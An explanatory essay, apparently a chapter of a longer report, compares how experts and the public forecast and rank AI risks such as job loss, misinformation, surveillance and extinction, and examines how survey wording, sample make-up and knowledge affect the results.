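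The question about unemployment was the closest to a risk item. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least 80% of the work they do now. Sacher and colleagues found that in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. If staff and members of the public who expect AI to do none of their work also predict similar unemployment, staff should expect more unemployment overall. That would be the opposite of Pew's result, in which experts were less likely than the public to expect fewer jobs.

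The public's forecasts were lower than the staff's but still implied unusually fast economic growth. The researchers put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model to calculate the US growth they implied for 2030. The median was 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public. The public's figure is about twice the usual US rate.

Anthropic's staff use the newest models every day and may know about improvements that outsiders haven't seen. But people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join such a company, and its value depends on that progress. Staff from every department took part, so the sample also includes people who don't do AI research. The 91% is therefore better evidence of what people inside one leading company believe than of what AI experts in general believe, especially since the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected much slower progress than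 the leaders of AI companies did.

### A harmful event by 2050

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected from its panel in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public gave 35%.

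On this question the public expected less harm than the experts did. Pew found the opposite in 2024, when the public was more likely than experts to expect major harm from AI within 20 years. But the two surveys measured different things, since Pew counted the people who thought major harm likely, while the institute reports the median probability that respondents gave.

The wording could explain much of the contradiction. Pew left "major harm" undefined, so an expert who had extinction in mind could reasonably call it unlikely. The institute set a much lower threshold, which a single plane crash caused by faulty AI software could meet. Its forecasters most often expected the harm to come from errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by military systems. A member of the public who didn't think of a failing power grid would probably give a lower estimate, just as people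 in the 1978 car experiment overlooked the causes missing from the diagram.

The long period may also have lowered the public's answer, because people may not work out how a small annual risk adds up over 24 years. A steady risk of about 4% a year produces a 62% chance by the end of 2050, while 1.7% a year produces 35%. The expert samples differ too, since Pew's experts were mostly conference authors and speakers, while the institute's panel included many economists and policy researchers.

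### Extinction by 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute had asked about much worse outcomes in a tournament it ran from June to October 2022, described in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). Superforecasters and specialists in various threats to humanity made forecasts, then tried to persuade one another.

In a forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. Months of argument did little to close the gap. Later accounts sometimes give only one of these numbers. For example, IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the tournament put the risk near 3%, without mentioning that this was the specialists' figure.

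The institute later brought together 22 people, chosen because they disagreed about the danger. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* reports that the concerned group, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Because of how participants were selected, neither number shows what specialists or superforecasters typically believe. The institute also checked the tournament's short-term forecasts and found that both specialists and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so.

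In the 2026 survey, the institute asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progress was slow up to 2030, and at 10% if it was rapid. The institute's summary gives no public median for this question, so it doesn't show whether the public would again give a lower number.

### How the format changes small probabilities

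The institute also surveyed US college graduates at the time of the 2022 tournament. When it asked for a percentage, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. That was close to the tournament experts' 6% and well above the superforecasters' 1%.

The institute showed other graduates the odds of some rare events for comparison, then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million. Changing the format reduced the estimate by a factor of 750,000, far more than the difference between any two groups of forecasters in the tournament.

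A percentage scale makes small probabilities hard to express. If the scale allows only whole numbers, someone who thinks an event has a 1 in 10,000 chance must choose between 0% and 1%, and 1% is a hundred times too high. Someone with no estimate in mind may choose 5% because it seems safely low. The other format may bias answers downward, because its examples draw attention to very rare events. Most respondents probably have no settled estimate of extinction risk, so neither 5% nor 1 in 15 million clearly reflects what they believe.

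Paying people for accuracy doesn't solve this problem. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001, so a forecaster would lose almost nothing by giving a probability ten times too high. Forecasters who correctly predicted human extinction also couldn't collect a reward, because they would be dead.

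Lay estimates of extinction risk are therefore weak evidence of whether the public is more or less worried than experts. The same applies to estimates from the 18-risk survey, which used sliders from 0 to 100. The format probably matters less for forecasts like the public's 35% chance of a major harmful event, because people can easily express chances of that size as percentages.

Experts' forecasts can be misread too. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that its average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The question had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of progress. Someone who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid", would also have answered 23%. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after critics pointed this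 out.

### What a low or high risk score can mean

A risk score combines a belief about how much AI will change with a belief about how dangerous that change would be. The experts' forecasts for an AI catastrophe by 2100 show how much the first belief matters. Suppose two people both accept the experts' figures of 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that progress must be one or the other. If the first person gives rapid progress a 20% chance, his or her overall estimate is

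0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%.

If the second gives it an 80% chance, the estimate is

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%.

The second person's estimate is more than twice as high, although the two agree completely about how dangerous each kind of progress would be. The public's lower forecast of a major harmful event could likewise come from expecting AI to be less capable, rather than from trusting it more.

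People can also be very concerned about AI's effects while making low forecasts of its use. The public expected fewer people to use AI for daily companionship by 2040 than the experts did. Yet in Pew's survey, the public was much more concerned than experts that AI would weaken connections between people. The public may think each additional AI companion does more damage than experts believe, or may worry about other effects of AI on relationships. If AI companions spread as fast as the experts expect, public concern could rise further even if nobody changes their mind about how harmful they are.

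## Where the rankings agree and part

Six surveys from the early 2020s asked experts and the public about enough of the same risks to compare their rankings. In the table, each cell gives the experts' rank first and the public's second. The headings give the number of items ranked, because seventh place is last on Pew's list and near the top of the German one.

| Risk | Bao, 2020–22 (5 items) | Brauner and colleagues, 2023 (71) | Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2023 (18) | Elon University, 2023 (8) | O’Donovan and colleagues and ONS, 2023–24 (at least 7) | Pew Research Center, 2024 (7) |
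|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 2nd / tied 1st | 16th / 18th | No separate gap reported | 7th / 2nd | Outside the top four in both groups | 7th / 6th |
| Surveillance and privacy | 3rd / 3rd | Watching private life: 6th / 2nd; knowing everything about me: 2nd / 6th | No separate gap reported | 1st / 1st | 2nd / 1st | 3rd / 2nd |
| Loss of control and extinction | Not asked | Loss of control: 18th / 8th; extinction: 23rd / 28th | Voters gave higher likelihoods | Experts only | Researchers only, in free text | Not on the list; "major harm" likely: 20% / 35% |
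| Misinformation | Not asked | AI writes the news: 4th / 14th | No separate gap reported | Not asked | 1st / 2nd | 1st / 3rd |
| Crime and other misuse | Not asked | 1st / 1st | Voters gave higher likelihoods and impacts | Not asked | 3rd / 3rd | Impersonation: 2nd / 1st |

The missing ranks matter as much as the ones given. Only the German study ranks all five kinds of risk for both experts and the public, and it has the fewest expert answers per item.

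### Misinformation and misuse

Experts and the public both put false information and crime near the top of the short lists that included them. Experts rank false information a little higher than the public does. The difference is only one or two places, which would mean little in a single survey, but it appears in both Pew's survey and the British one, and the German academics also ranked AI-written news well above where the public did. The public's first choice was impersonation in Pew's survey and misuse of personal data in the British one, both of which have an identifiable victim.

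"Misinformation" covers several different dangers. Pew's item was "people getting inaccurate information from AI", which includes a chatbot's mistakes as well as deliberate lies. O'Donovan's team separated the two when it sorted researchers' free-text worries. False or misleading content accounted for 8.8% of answers, and hallucinations and other limits on accuracy for 4.0%. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* has one item on society losing the ability to tell what is true, classed as an accident, and another on a hostile power using deepfakes to destabilise a country, classed as geopolitical. Two people who agree that misinformation is a leading risk could therefore be thinking of different things, such as invented legal citations and election interference.

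Experts and the public agree most about misuse when it involves ordinary crime. Gruetzemacher's three misuse items were terrorists making a biological or chemical weapon, terrorists using autonomous weapons, and major cyberattacks on civilian targets. Voters rated these higher than experts did, even after allowing for voters' higher ratings in general. The extra gap was 0.595 for impact and 0.319 for likelihood, on the same logit scale as the overall gap. If the two gaps simply add, voters would give about 78 for impact to a misuse item that experts rate 50, compared with 66 for an item with only the overall gap.

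### Job loss

On jobs, the size of the gap depends on the question.

| Question about jobs | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| How likely AI is to displace workers, from 1 to 7 (Bao) | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Risk of AI that "destroys many jobs", from −100 to +100 (Brauner) | 46 | 49 |
| Benefit of the same scenario (Brauner) | 13 | −14 |
| Value of the same scenario (Brauner) | 3 | −34 |
| Expect a mainly negative effect on employment (Elon) | 43% | 55% |
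| Expect fewer jobs in 20 years (Pew) | 39% | 64% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job loss (Pew) | 25% | 56% |

Experts and the public hardly differ in the first two rows, which concern whether AI will take over existing jobs and how risky that would be. They differ in the other five, which concern the net effect on employment or people's judgment of it. This pattern fits the German finding that experts considered it much more likely than the public did that AI would create many jobs. The scales and samples also differ from row to row, which could explain some of the contrast. Brauner's three rows are the best evidence because the same people answered all three questions about the same scenario.

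Elon's survey was the only one in which the public ranked jobs much higher among AI's risks than experts did. In the others, the two groups' rankings of jobs differed much less than Pew's 31-point gap in concern would suggest.

Gruetzemacher's survey asked about jobs under the title "Economic instability". The question described destabilised labour markets, obsolete skills and "significant job losses", while a separate item covered a financial meltdown. The paper names only misuse and existential risks as classes on which voters differed from the shared pattern. That suggests no unusual gap on jobs, although averaging all the economic risks could hide a gap on one item.

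### Surveillance and privacy

Privacy was in the top three for both groups on every short list that included it, and neither group was consistently more worried. The public was more concerned than experts by 11 points in Pew's survey and by a smaller margin in the British comparison. Experts were more negative by 13 points in Elon's survey, but that gap disappears if unsure members of the public are excluded. In Bao's data, the two groups' averages are identical.

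Most of these items were about personal data, which is only part of surveillance. A company that trains a model on someone's photographs and a police force that tracks the same person with cameras both threaten privacy, but different laws would restrain them. Gruetzemacher's privacy question listed both the spread of surveillance and the demand for training data as examples. Only the German study had separate questions about being watched. The academics and the public gave almost the same risk rating to AI that "supervises our private life" (65 and 67). The academics gave a higher rating than the public to AI that supervises behaviour in public (62 and 46), but that difference is within the margin of error.

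### Loss of control and extinction

The public has tended to think AI catastrophes more likely than experts do. The German study found this for loss of control and extinction, Pew's for "major harm", and Gruetzemacher's for the existential scenarios. In Gruetzemacher's study, voters generally gave higher likelihood ratings than experts, and the gap was 0.656 larger for the existential scenarios. Where experts would answer 10%, the general gap alone implies that voters would answer 13%, and the two gaps together imply about 23%. The main exception is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, in which the public gave a lower probability than experts to a much smaller disaster.

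The public may also rank loss of control higher than experts do, but this is much less certain. The only evidence is from the German study, where the academics ranked it 18th and the public ranked it 8th, and the academics' rank could be anywhere from 5th to 37th. Extinction, by contrast, ranked five places lower with the public. None of the surveys with a thousand or more experts gave both groups a list that included loss of control, job loss and misinformation.

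Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that respondents who thought an AI takeover of government would be very harmful tended to think the same of a collapse of civilisation, with a correlation of 0.81 among experts and 0.74 among voters. But the two groups differed more in how their likelihood ratings were related. Voters who thought misuse likely also tended to think geopolitical conflict likely, and those who expected conflict tended to expect catastrophe, while experts mostly judged such risks separately. Some voters may think one danger leads to another, or they may rate everything high or everything low, as many of the German public seem to have done.

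### The American public in 2025 and 2026

The public's answers in the table are at least two years old, and newer polls show a different order. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents saw 20 possible harms, flagged those that concerned them personally and rated how worried they were. Job loss came first, with 64% at least somewhat worried, followed by dependence on AI for thinking (56%) and misinformation (52%). No other harm worried a majority, but criminal use and surveillance were among the next most common concerns.

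Job loss had ranked sixth of seven for the public in Pew's 2024 survey. Pew counted only people who were very or extremely concerned, but that stricter threshold doesn't explain the lower rank. Including people who were somewhat concerned raises Pew's figure for job loss to 86%, still behind impersonation (94%), misuse of personal information (93%) and inaccurate information (92%). Opinion may have changed in the 15 months between the surveys, but the lists, panels and answer formats also changed, so the rise from sixth to first can't be read as a trend.

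Another survey put job loss below other effects of AI. Each year, Chapman University in California asks Americans how much they fear a long list of things, only some of which involve AI. According to Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026), AI harming the political process ranked third in the spring of 2026, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh. AI replacing people at work ranked lower, but still in the top 25. Someone who expects AI to cause mass unemployment could express that fear under the item on the economy.

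The same results suggest that AI has become a leading fear. In the polls from 2023 and earlier, Americans worried less about AI than about nuclear war, climate change or pandemics. By 2026, AI's effects on politics and the economy both ranked above climate change. But Chapman's items named specific harms, which may be easier to fear than "AI" in general.

Dependence on AI, the second most common fear in Anthropic's survey, has no row in the table because most of the paired surveys didn't include it. The nearest item in the German study was AI that "makes society lazy". Academics rated its risk at 10 and the public at 38, a gap slightly larger than the margin of error. In the free-text answers that O'Donovan's team collected, 2.3% of researchers named the loss of skills as their main worry and 3.3% named overuse. The pessimism about human traits in Elon's 2025 canvassing suggests that experts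 may take the subject more seriously now. For the public, the fear is mostly about the future. Only about a fifth of those who worried about dependence told Anthropic that they would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who did not worry about it.

Concern about losing control of AI was widespread by September 2026. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, from that month, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from that month, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Quinnipiac's 73% measures concern, so it can't be compared with the 35% who told Pew in 2024 that major harm was very or extremely likely.

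In 2026, the public was highly concerned about loss of control over AI but gave it only a middling rank among AI risks. When Quinnipiac made people choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous AI agents. Americans in Anthropic's survey also cited criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". A poll that asked only about human survival would not have shown this ranking.

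In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report on a poll that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC conducted from 24 to 28 September. About eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Respondents could call every goal important, so they didn't have to rank them, and the poll doesn't show which of these two they would give up first. Economic growth and less environmental damage also had majority support. About half of adults rated innovation highly important, and slightly fewer rated competition with China that way.

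In Britain, too, the figure for concern about jobs depends on how the question is asked. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports that 69% of UK workers were worried about the economic impact of job losses from AI. When adults ticked possible harms on a list for the official statistics, job loss wasn't in the top four.

### How wording moves the figures

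*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five US surveys from 2026 that asked for an overall view of AI. All five found more negative views than positive, but the margin varied greatly. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of nearly six to one. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good than harm, a ratio of 1.6 to one.

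Pew offered a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", which 37% chose. For Pew's result to match Quinnipiac's, about 25 of those 37 points would have to move to the positive side and only 3 to the negative side. Many people in the middle may therefore lean towards a positive view of AI when they have to choose, though being excited about AI is not quite the same as expecting it to do good. It is unclear how this affects the gap between experts and the public, because 38% of each group chose the middle answer in Pew's 2024 survey.

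People's ratings of AI risk also depend heavily on who would bear the risk. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults. Almost half (48.6%) thought AI would be very or extremely risky for society, while 34.7% thought so for the average American and 24.1% for themselves. That 24.5-point range is more than twice the average gap between experts and the public across Pew's seven concerns. If researchers asked experts about society and the public about their own lives, the difference in wording alone could create or hide a gap of that size.

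Answers about the pace of AI also depend on how the question is worded. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. Quinnipiac, which published its results two days after that poll closed, asked what AI companies should do. Thirty per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Together that is 77%, 13 points above the AP-NORC figure. The mention of safety in one option may have led some people who had no objection to the current pace to answer differently.

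Roser used only surveys that recruited people at random, and left out online panels that anyone can join. In one such panel, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew asked a random sample the same question, only 3% did. Anthropic's respondents came from YouGov's online panel, so its survey would not have qualified. Its published margin of error of 0.6 points reflects the huge sample but doesn't account for who joins the panel. The order of the fears is probably more reliable than the percentages. People who click at random add roughly the same amount to every item, which narrows the differences between items but seldom reverses them. The order could still be distorted if panel members use computers more than average and such people fear different things.

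### Experts since 2024

All the expert ranks in the table come from 2024 or earlier. Stanford HAI's 2026 review of AI data still used Pew's 2024 figures for the disagreement over jobs. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute put the same questions to experts and the public, but it asked for forecasts. Anthropic's August 2026 survey of its own staff and US adults, which was separate from its survey of Americans' hopes and fears, also asked for forecasts. No 2026 survey seems to have given both groups the same list of harms. The public's ranking has changed since the experts were surveyed, and it is uncertain whether the experts' ranking has changed too.

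The closest expert equivalent is a Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a Delphi study, participants typically rate a list, see how the group answered and then rate it again. This one had 272 participants, 269 of whom had worked professionally on AI risk for at least two years. About 45% of those who named an employer worked at universities and 4% at leading AI companies. People who choose to work on the dangers of AI probably rate them higher than other AI researchers do.

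In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged that practical safeguards would make the harms less severe. They still put the likelihood of catastrophic harm above 10% for five risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. They put it above 5% for all 24 risks on the list.

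Unemployment is among the five and misinformation is not, the reverse of Pew's result, in which experts put inaccurate information first and job loss last. The two studies asked different questions, so this difference doesn't show that experts changed their minds after 2024. The Delphi item combined unemployment with inequality, so a respondent worried about either could rate it highly. The Delphi figures also measure the chance of catastrophe, whereas Pew measured concern. An expert who thinks false information is widespread but doubts that it will cause a catastrophe could have given both sets of answers without a change of mind.

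## Knowledge and the make-up of the samples

One common explanation for the public's greater worry about AI is that the public knows less about it. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, scientists and policymakers have often blamed ignorance for public mistrust of other technologies. O'Donovan's team considers this knowledge-deficit explanation flawed, but some AI researchers seem to accept it. In the team's survey, AI researchers who worked for companies were more likely than other researchers to think the public worries too much about AI's risks.

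If the explanation is right, better-informed members of the public should worry less than the rest of the public. Giving people information should also bring their ratings and rankings of the risks closer to those of the experts.

### Knowledge and worry within the public

The public seems to know less than experts about where AI is already in use. Eileen Yam of Pew Research Center told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in 2025 that nearly 80% of experts thought people in the United States interacted with AI at least several times a day, while 27% of adults said they did so themselves. Some of the gap may come from asking the experts about other people and the adults about themselves.

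The evidence that knowledge reduces worry comes mostly from studies of trust. Brauner and colleagues cite Crockett's 2020 comparison, in which computer science students trusted AI more than the general public did and saw less risk in it. They also cite a 2024 study by Novozhilova and colleagues, which found that people with more technological competence and familiarity with AI trusted it more. But people can trust AI systems and still be concerned about AI. For example, someone might trust a chatbot's recipes and still worry about faked videos at election time.

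According to Brauner's team, Lee, Chung and colleagues found in *Public Perceptions of ChatGPT* (2024) that people who knew more about ChatGPT saw more risk in AI, as did people with more education or more interest in politics. This is the opposite of what the knowledge-deficit explanation predicts. Brauner's team suggests that a critical mindset might explain these results.

Pew Research Center asked Americans both how much they had heard about AI and how they felt about it, so its polls allow a rough check over time.

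| Survey | Had heard or read "a lot" about AI | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 26% | 38% |
| July–August 2023 | 33% | 52% |
| August 2024 | 40% | 51% |

Awareness rose by 14 points and concern by 13. If hearing about AI reassured people, concern should have fallen, unless something else pushed it up. The release of ChatGPT just before the first of these polls may well have done so. People can also hear a lot about AI without understanding it.

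Knowledge may raise concern about some risks and lower it for others. In Pew's survey, bias ranked higher among the experts than among the public, perhaps because the experts had read more about systems that discriminate. The experts were also more pessimistic than the public about truck drivers' jobs. People who know more therefore don't always worry less, though a knowledge deficit could still explain the public's greater worry about other items.

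### An hour of information at Harvard

A direct test would give people information and measure how their views change. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

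Before and after the event, 89 people chose a range for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| How much they had heard about the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
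| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People who knew little about the subject changed their answers most, but they moved away from AI researchers' typical answer. When Grace's team asked AI researchers a similar question in 2023, the median answer was 5% and the average was 16.2%. The table also provides little evidence about experts, because it includes only ten, all self-described, and 20% of them is two people.

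The result is better evidence about persuasion than about knowledge. The audience heard mainly from a speaker who thinks the danger is very high, and a talk by a sceptic might have lowered their estimates. There was no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

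The answers from before the talk may be more informative. At that point, people in this unusual audience who had heard a great deal about the arguments gave much the same risk estimates as people who had heard little. The event then created a link between familiarity and perceived risk.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment designed to separate the effect of information from the effect of its slant. Participants answered questions about AI, read one of five packets of articles and then answered again. Four packets described AI systems, with or without language that made them sound human, and the fifth covered severe, large-scale risks. This is a better test than a single talk because every participant learns something about AI, but only some read mainly about its dangers.

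Testing the prediction about order would also require asking about several risks. The Harvard survey asked about the likelihood of only one, so it can't show whether information would change how people rank, say, job loss against misinformation.

### Enthusiasts choose the course and the job

Even a strong correlation between knowledge and low concern wouldn't show that knowledge reduces concern. People who like AI are more likely to study it and work in it, so they may have been less worried before they learned about it.

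Suppose that a university has 500 students who are enthusiastic about AI and 500 who are not. Of the enthusiasts, 20% are highly concerned about its risks, compared with 60% of the others. An AI course attracts 30% of the enthusiasts and 5% of the others, and it changes nobody's mind. The course then has 150 enthusiasts and 25 others, and the share who are highly concerned is

(0.2 × 150 + 0.6 × 25) / 175 ≈ 26%.

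Among the 825 students who didn't take it, the share is

(0.2 × 350 + 0.6 × 475) / 825 ≈ 43%.

A survey would find students who had taken the course 17 points less likely to be highly concerned, even though the course had no effect. The same process could be stronger among professional researchers, who have made several such choices. Kestin and Soares mention career selection as one reason AI researchers might underestimate the danger.

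Selection can also work in the other direction. Some people study AI because it frightens them, and people who were already worried about ChatGPT may have read more about it. The correlation Lee and colleagues found is therefore as ambiguous as those between familiarity and trust. It counts against a simple version of the knowledge-deficit explanation, but it doesn't show that learning about ChatGPT makes people worry.

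Researchers can reduce this problem by recording people's opinions before they gain the knowledge. *ChatGPT Use Reduces Uncertainty on Healthcare AI* reports on a large group of people in Denmark who gave their views on AI in healthcare before ChatGPT's release and again two years later. The group as a whole became more cautious. But people who had tried ChatGPT were less likely to be undecided, and those who started out undecided were more likely than non-users to end up seeing more benefits than risks.

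This is some of the better evidence that experience with AI can make people more favourable to it. But it doesn't come from an experiment. People chose whether to use ChatGPT, and undecided people who tried it may already have been more curious or optimistic than those who didn't. Using a chatbot also teaches people little about surveillance or weapons, so the effect may not extend to a whole list of risks.

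### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed a less direct relationship between knowledge and opinion, which he called the certainty trough. The people who produce knowledge about a technology tend to be quite uncertain about it, because they see failed tests and doubtful assumptions. People one step away, such as managers who are committed to the technology but see only the finished results, are more certain. Uncertainty rises again among outsiders who distrust the technology or prefer an alternative. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology, the middle group is at the bottom of the trough.

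If this applies to AI, the engineer who trains a model should be less sure of its safety than the executive who reads a summary of the test results, and the most confident people in the debate would not be the best informed. The idea concerns certainty rather than worry, so the engineer's uncertainty could make them more or less worried than the executive.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their survey supports a version of the idea that "distance lends enchantment". They found a wide range of hopes and fears among AI researchers, and more uncertainty than the public debate suggests. But a wide range of opinions doesn't mean that individual researchers are uncertain. Half of them could be certain that AI will be a triumph and the other half certain that it will be a disaster.

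In Pew Research Center's survey, 6% of experts and 16% of the public were unsure how AI would affect the United States over the next 20 years. This doesn't refute MacKenzie, who expected outsiders to be uncertain too. A proper test would put the same questions to people in the middle, such as investors and executives, and compare their certainty with that of the researchers who build the systems.

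The Harvard event provides a little supporting evidence. After about an hour of learning about the subject second-hand, people who had previously heard only a little about AI's existential risk became more confident in their estimates by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 points for the whole audience. Their confidence rose even though nobody can yet settle the question.

### Age, sex and education

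Experts and the public differ in more than knowledge. Rowe and Wright reviewed nine studies of expert and lay judgments of risk and found little evidence that experts judged risks differently from the public, or more accurately. In the more recent studies, the experts differed from the lay groups in social and demographic traits known to correlate with risk judgments.

*Aviation Risk Perception* (Thomson, Önkal and colleagues, 2004) cites a Dutch study of the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail at the start of the year 2000. Of the experts, 93% were male and 88% were highly educated, compared with 63% and 41% of the lay group. The experts were also ten years younger on average (38 versus 48). If younger, educated men worry less about technology in general, the experts would have seemed calmer than the lay group even without knowing anything about computers.

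The AI surveys have the same problem, because their experts were mostly men. Men made up 78% of the academics in Brauner's survey but 48% of its public sample. They made up 81% of the researchers in O'Donovan's survey and 74% of Pew's experts. Brauner and colleagues write that expertise "significantly influences" people's ratings, but their main test compared the two groups without adjusting for age or sex, so any effect of age or sex would be counted as an effect of expertise.

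However, most computer experts are young, educated men, as Thomson's team points out, so a study that matched the groups on these traits would sample either an unusual set of experts or an unusual public.

Thomson's team was able to compare two closely matched groups. They asked 36 experienced helicopter pilots and 28 trainees to rate the riskiness of 13 kinds of incident from 0 to 100. All the participants were Turkish men who had attended the same military academy and aviation school. The experienced pilots had flown an average of 2,412 hours, and the trainees 55.

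The experienced pilots rated five of the 13 incidents significantly lower than the trainees did, including electrical failures (30 compared with 50) and lightning strikes (49 compared with 69). Their ratings also matched the actual frequency of the incidents better, with an average correlation of 0.29, compared with −0.04 for the trainees. This suggests that expertise can change people's judgments of risk even when sex, nationality and education are the same. Age could also explain the difference, since the experienced pilots were about 11 years older on average.

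The pilots and trainees still ranked the incidents in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between the two groups' average ratings. The pilots' ratings were about 6 points lower on average. In the AI surveys, too, the groups broadly agreed on the order but differed in how high their ratings were overall.

Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments*, compared underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, with university students. They found that both groups had trouble accurately estimating the chances of potentially lethal events but were quite good at ranking them. A lack of expertise may therefore distort people's sense of how large risks are without much affecting how they rank them.

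The pilots had advantages that AI researchers often lack. Thomson and colleagues draw on a framework by Bolger and Wright, which predicts that experts will do well when the task resembles their daily work and they get good feedback on past judgments. After a helicopter accident, a committee investigates, and every unit receives the report. An AI researcher may get similar feedback about inaccurate chatbots, but not about mass unemployment or extinction. Knowledge of AI might therefore improve judgments of some risks much more than others.

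### Reweighting Pew's experts

Pew Research Center found that 56% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected this, which makes it possible to estimate how much of the gap comes from the mix of men and women in the samples.

If m is the share of men in the expert sample, then

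63m + 36(1 − m) = 56,

which gives m = 20/27, or about 74%. This matches the share of men that Pew reports. If men and women counted equally, the experts' figure would be

(63 + 36) / 2 = 49.5%.

Adjusting for the experts' sex ratio would reduce the gap with the public from 39 points to 32.5, so the ratio accounts for about a sixth of the gap. The adjusted figure has a margin of error of nearly 4 points because only about 213 of the experts were women.

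The result depends on which group we adjust. Among the public, 22% of men and 12% of women expected a positive effect. If the public sample had the experts' mix of men and women, its figure would rise only to about 20%, leaving a gap of 36 points. This adjustment is smaller than the one for the experts because men and women differ by 10 points among the public and by 27 among the experts.

Sex can't explain most of the gap in either case, since female experts were more positive than men among the public. We also don't know why female experts were less positive than male experts. More of them may study the social effects of AI, for example, and fewer may design hardware.

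The original 56% is the better figure for what AI experts think, because most people in the field are men. The reweighted 49.5% is more useful for estimating how much expertise itself changes people's opinions.

The sex ratio could also affect the order of risks. In O'Donovan and colleagues' free-text question, about 8% of women and 4% of men named bias as their main worry. Bias came eighth overall, with 4.5% of the answers. Weighting men and women equally would raise it to about 6%, enough for fifth place if the other categories stayed the same. But the male and female experts surveyed by Pew Research Center ranked four areas that AI might improve in the same order. Both were most hopeful about medical care, followed by the economy, schools and the environment, although the women's figures were 17 to 26 points lower.

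Ethnicity matters about as much as sex in Pew's data. Half of the experts were Asian, and 31% of Asian adults among the public expected a positive effect, compared with 15% of white adults. If the public had the experts' ethnic mix, its figure would rise from 17% to about 24%. This estimate is rough, partly because Pew's figures for Asian adults cover only English speakers. The adjustments for sex and ethnicity may overlap, but even if we add them together, a gap of about 25 points remains.

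Education is harder to adjust for, because 86% of Pew's experts had postgraduate training and few members of the public do. Adjusting for it might not narrow the gap. In the study by Lee and colleagues, more educated people saw more risk in AI, so a public as educated as the experts might be even more worried.

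## Values, trust, personal stakes and the media

Even after adjustments for sex and ethnicity, the experts surveyed by Pew Research Center were about 25 percentage points more likely than the public to expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States. Differences in knowledge may explain some of that gap. But experts and the public also differ in their values, whom they trust, what they stand to gain or lose from AI, and where they hear about it.

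### Which values each group puts first

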